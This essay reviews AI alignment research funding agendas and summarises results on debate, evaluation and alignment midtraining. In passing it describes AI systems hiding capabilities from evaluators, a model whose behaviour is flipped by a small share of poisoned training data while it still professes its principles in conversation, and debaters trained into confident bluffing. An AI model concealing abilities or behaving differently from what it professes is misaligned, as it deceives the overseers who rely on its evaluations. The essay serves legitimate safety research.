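UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity (which problems a computer can solve with limited time and memory), economics and game theory, probability, and learning theory. The next two are guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and cognitive science. The last four are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), benchmarks, the later stages of training, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even when a model attempts it.

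The agenda looks like this partly because AISI wrote it to recruit researchers. It gave each discipline its own set of questions and suggested that readers go straight to theirs. The agenda contains a lot of economics because AISI wanted to attract economists. Some areas have much more detail than others, but AISI warned applicants not to take this as a sign of importance.

Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas in its 2025 call, and most involve experiments on language models, such as provoking misbehaviour or planting a hidden flaw in a model to see whether safety training removes it. Only two areas come under the heading "Trust from first principles". One, which was among the funder's eight favourite topics, is using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of very rare misbehaviour. The other is the theory of why models generalise well or badly. Open Philanthropy set a high bar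 for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and admitted that its list favoured subjects its own grant evaluators knew.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets three aims for 2026: to understand and forecast misalignment in the most advanced models, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that outperform their supervisors or interact with each other. Theory fits these aims mostly as a source of predictions to test.

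ARIA's programme is the most mathematical of the four. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes several teams working on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into systems. Others work on certificates, which are compact arguments that let a computer quickly check that a system meets its specification. ARIA's theorists mostly want to check what an AI produces or controls, whereas the Alignment Project's theorists mostly want to know how the AI itself will behave.

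### The awards and their first results

The awards seem to mix theory and empirical work more than the agenda does. The economists' project is theoretical, and so is Ben Van Roy's at Stanford. His grant is for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E. Silverstein and Ganguli's project falls in between. Their training method has a theoretical basis, but the grant pays them to test it at a meaningful scale and find out whether its predictability helps them steer training towards aligned models, according to UK AISI. LawZero is building a system, and the Tübingen group studies how models respond to tests. These projects are not a representative sample, because AISI picked some to show the range of the portfolio and universities publicised others.

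At least two groups of grantees published results in September 2026, seven months after the awards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a developer who must set rules for an AI without knowing its aims or abilities. They assume that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. In one of their examples, the right action depends on a fact about the world, θ, that the AI has information about. The developer's payoff from an action *a* is −(*a* − θ)², so large errors reduce it far more than small ones. The AI's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², so it prefers an action that differs from θ by *b*, its bias. The developer evaluates the AI and then decides which actions to permit.

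How well the developer can do depends on whether more capable AIs are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the developer can do as well as someone who knew each AI's ability and bias from the start. Intuitively, a capable AI gains by revealing its ability, because the developer will then want to give it more freedom. If more capable AIs are more biased, an AI that revealed its ability would lose some freedom, so it hides it. Evaluation is then futile, and the best policy is to offer every AI the same set of permitted actions.

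This matters because companies use evaluations to decide how widely to deploy a model. But the theorem does not show which of the two cases applies to real systems, and only experiments could settle that. Bergemann and colleagues call the paper preliminary and its examples deliberately stylised.

Grantees at the research organisation Arcadia Impact did experimental work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which developers train a partly trained model on many documents about how it should behave. They hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations where nobody has demonstrated the right behaviour.

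The team invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One version of the model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two principles gave the same answer. In tests where the principles conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, that model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

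Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples also transferred poorly. Reading the charter raised one of the larger models' compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not justify confidence in the method for powerful AI, though they accept that companies may use the method differently.

This is useful evidence about a prominent method, and it took less than a year to produce. The experiments cover a few artificial settings and models of up to 110 billion parameters. They do not explain why so few examples were enough or show whether a much larger model would be as fragile. These limits are a reason someone might want a theory.

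### The case for theory

AISI's main argument was that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The other agendas support this. Open Philanthropy planned to spend more than the Alignment Project did, mostly on experiments, and Resolution's founders describe most of the safety bets at AI companies as purely empirical. But a subject may be neglected because it is unpromising, so AISI also needs a reason to expect results.

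Open Philanthropy gave an argument for favouring theory, despite its own preferences. Many current safety techniques work only while an AI cannot completely outsmart the people overseeing it. Open Philanthropy doubted that engineering alone would overcome this limitation and thought that superintelligence would require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". OpenAI argued for independent research on the grounds that unusual ideas matter most if today's dominant methods fail, which also supports funding theory.

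Resolution's founders say that companies' methods are mostly reactive, and that they work now but nobody knows when they will stop working. They want reasons to believe that good behaviour in a test will carry over to situations too large or dangerous to test. The most ambitious is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably rare given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to produce one. They hope to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

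Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, also favour provable guarantees. In a statement published by UK AISI, Lincoln argued that such guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, meaning that a system is searching hard for loopholes in it. A proof also covers loopholes that testers have not found, as long as its assumptions are true.

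### Debate as an example

Those assumptions are the difficulty, as the work on debate shows.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for a weaker judge to check. The judge asks both AIs for their value at the halfway point. If they agree there, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. After about 20 rounds of halving, the dispute has narrowed to a single step, which the judge can check by hand. A false answer relies on at least one false step, so an AI that knows the calculation and reports it honestly will always beat one that lies. Honesty is then the best strategy for both, which game theorists call an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

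*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers AIs that know the right answer to a question when the human does not, and whose interests may differ from the human's. If the AIs reason ahead and make their best move at every stage, debate gives a more predictable result but favours the human only in some cases.

Even a stronger theorem would describe only where the debaters end up if both play perfectly. Training adjusts a network in small steps towards whatever persuades the current judge, and it might settle on confident bluffing instead. Resolution's founders hope learning theory will fill this gap.

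*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a further problem with debate. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, but a judgement that a model is safe usually rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in 170,000. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is 30%. The paper says that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way of dealing with this.

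Schmidt Sciences wrote that most work on overseeing superhuman systems had been theoretical, but that models had become capable enough for meaningful experiments. It therefore asked for experimental work. The theory was still useful because experimenters learned from it what to build. But research on debate may now benefit more from another experiment than from another theorem.

### Is theory too slow?

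*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* seems to contain the only direct comment on the fund's preference for theory. It called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", which reads more like surprise than a complaint. Shlegeris, the adviser whose group is known for experimental work on AI control, endorsed the fund's technical research in general terms and did not mention proofs.

The more serious case against favouring theory comes from people who want more of it. Resolution's founders, for example, admit that theory nonprofits have not yet influenced the most advanced models. The main alignment technique that companies use, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the better ones, owes a lot to experiments, including some by Irving.

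Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce anything usable. It still saw three ways such work could be useful in time. AI might take many years to become dangerously capable, society might slow its development, or AI assistants might do much of the research. Grantmakers have little control over the first two.

The September papers suggest that grants to academics do not have to be slow to produce papers. Getting a company to change its training is much harder, and the economists' paper is still far from instructions an engineer could follow.

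### ARIA's change of course

ARIA had to reconsider its own mix of mathematics and machine learning in 2025. Under its original plan, mathematicians would build tools for describing systems and proving things about them, a machine learning team with £18 million would develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety.

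ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, explains why the agency abandoned the machine learning award near the application deadline. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon be able to use the tools anyway, which made a special team worth much less. He already thought ARIA would probably pick no winner, and when a colleague suggested stopping immediately, ARIA did so.

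The £18 million went into the mathematical tools. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity, where one early idea was a firewall with a machine-checked proof that it works. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it would try to make society more resilient instead.

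ARIA cut the machine learning and expanded the tools, which include a strand of theory, so this was not a retreat from theory. ARIA's reasoning also supports AISI's choice, because if public funders should avoid work that companies will do anyway, they should probably fund more theory and fewer standard experiments.

However, ARIA's decision is not evidence that alignment theory will succeed. Nobody has yet defined what it means for an AI to do what people intend in a form that a computer could check, whereas an engineer can write down what a firewall should block. ARIA also acknowledges that the value of its approach depends on how aligned and reliable AI agents are, so it relies on others to make progress on alignment. Its original plan, published in early 2024, became outdated in less than two years, which is no longer than some Alignment Project grants last.

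### Can AI speed theory up?

Resolution's founders are betting that AI can shorten the wait. They point to coding agents that have been able to run experiments since late 2025, and to an AI system's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. AI has become considerably better at mathematics since that disproof.

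Proofs are well suited to automation because a computer can check them. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because it helps researchers decide which lines of automated work deserve more effort. They also want to alternate between theory and experiment so that researchers can use each to catch false progress in the other.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, although two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution the following month. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different model, which people often judge badly. If developers train AI systems to do research that wins human approval, the training will tend to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Later work exposes the remaining mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might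 discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

This is a bigger problem for experiments than for proofs, but it affects theory too. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI. An AI could prove many correct theorems about a form of debate that no company would use. The founders themselves suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

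Automation will also speed up some empirical work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. The advances of 2026 therefore help most with work that is easy to check, which includes most proofs and some experiments.

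AISI was probably right to favour theory, mainly because other funders and the companies were already paying for experiments. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, human theorists will be most useful for choosing the assumptions, and they will need experimenters to tell them which ones are realistic. Bergemann and colleagues have already raised a good question for the two groups to work on together, which is whether models become more biased as they become more capable.
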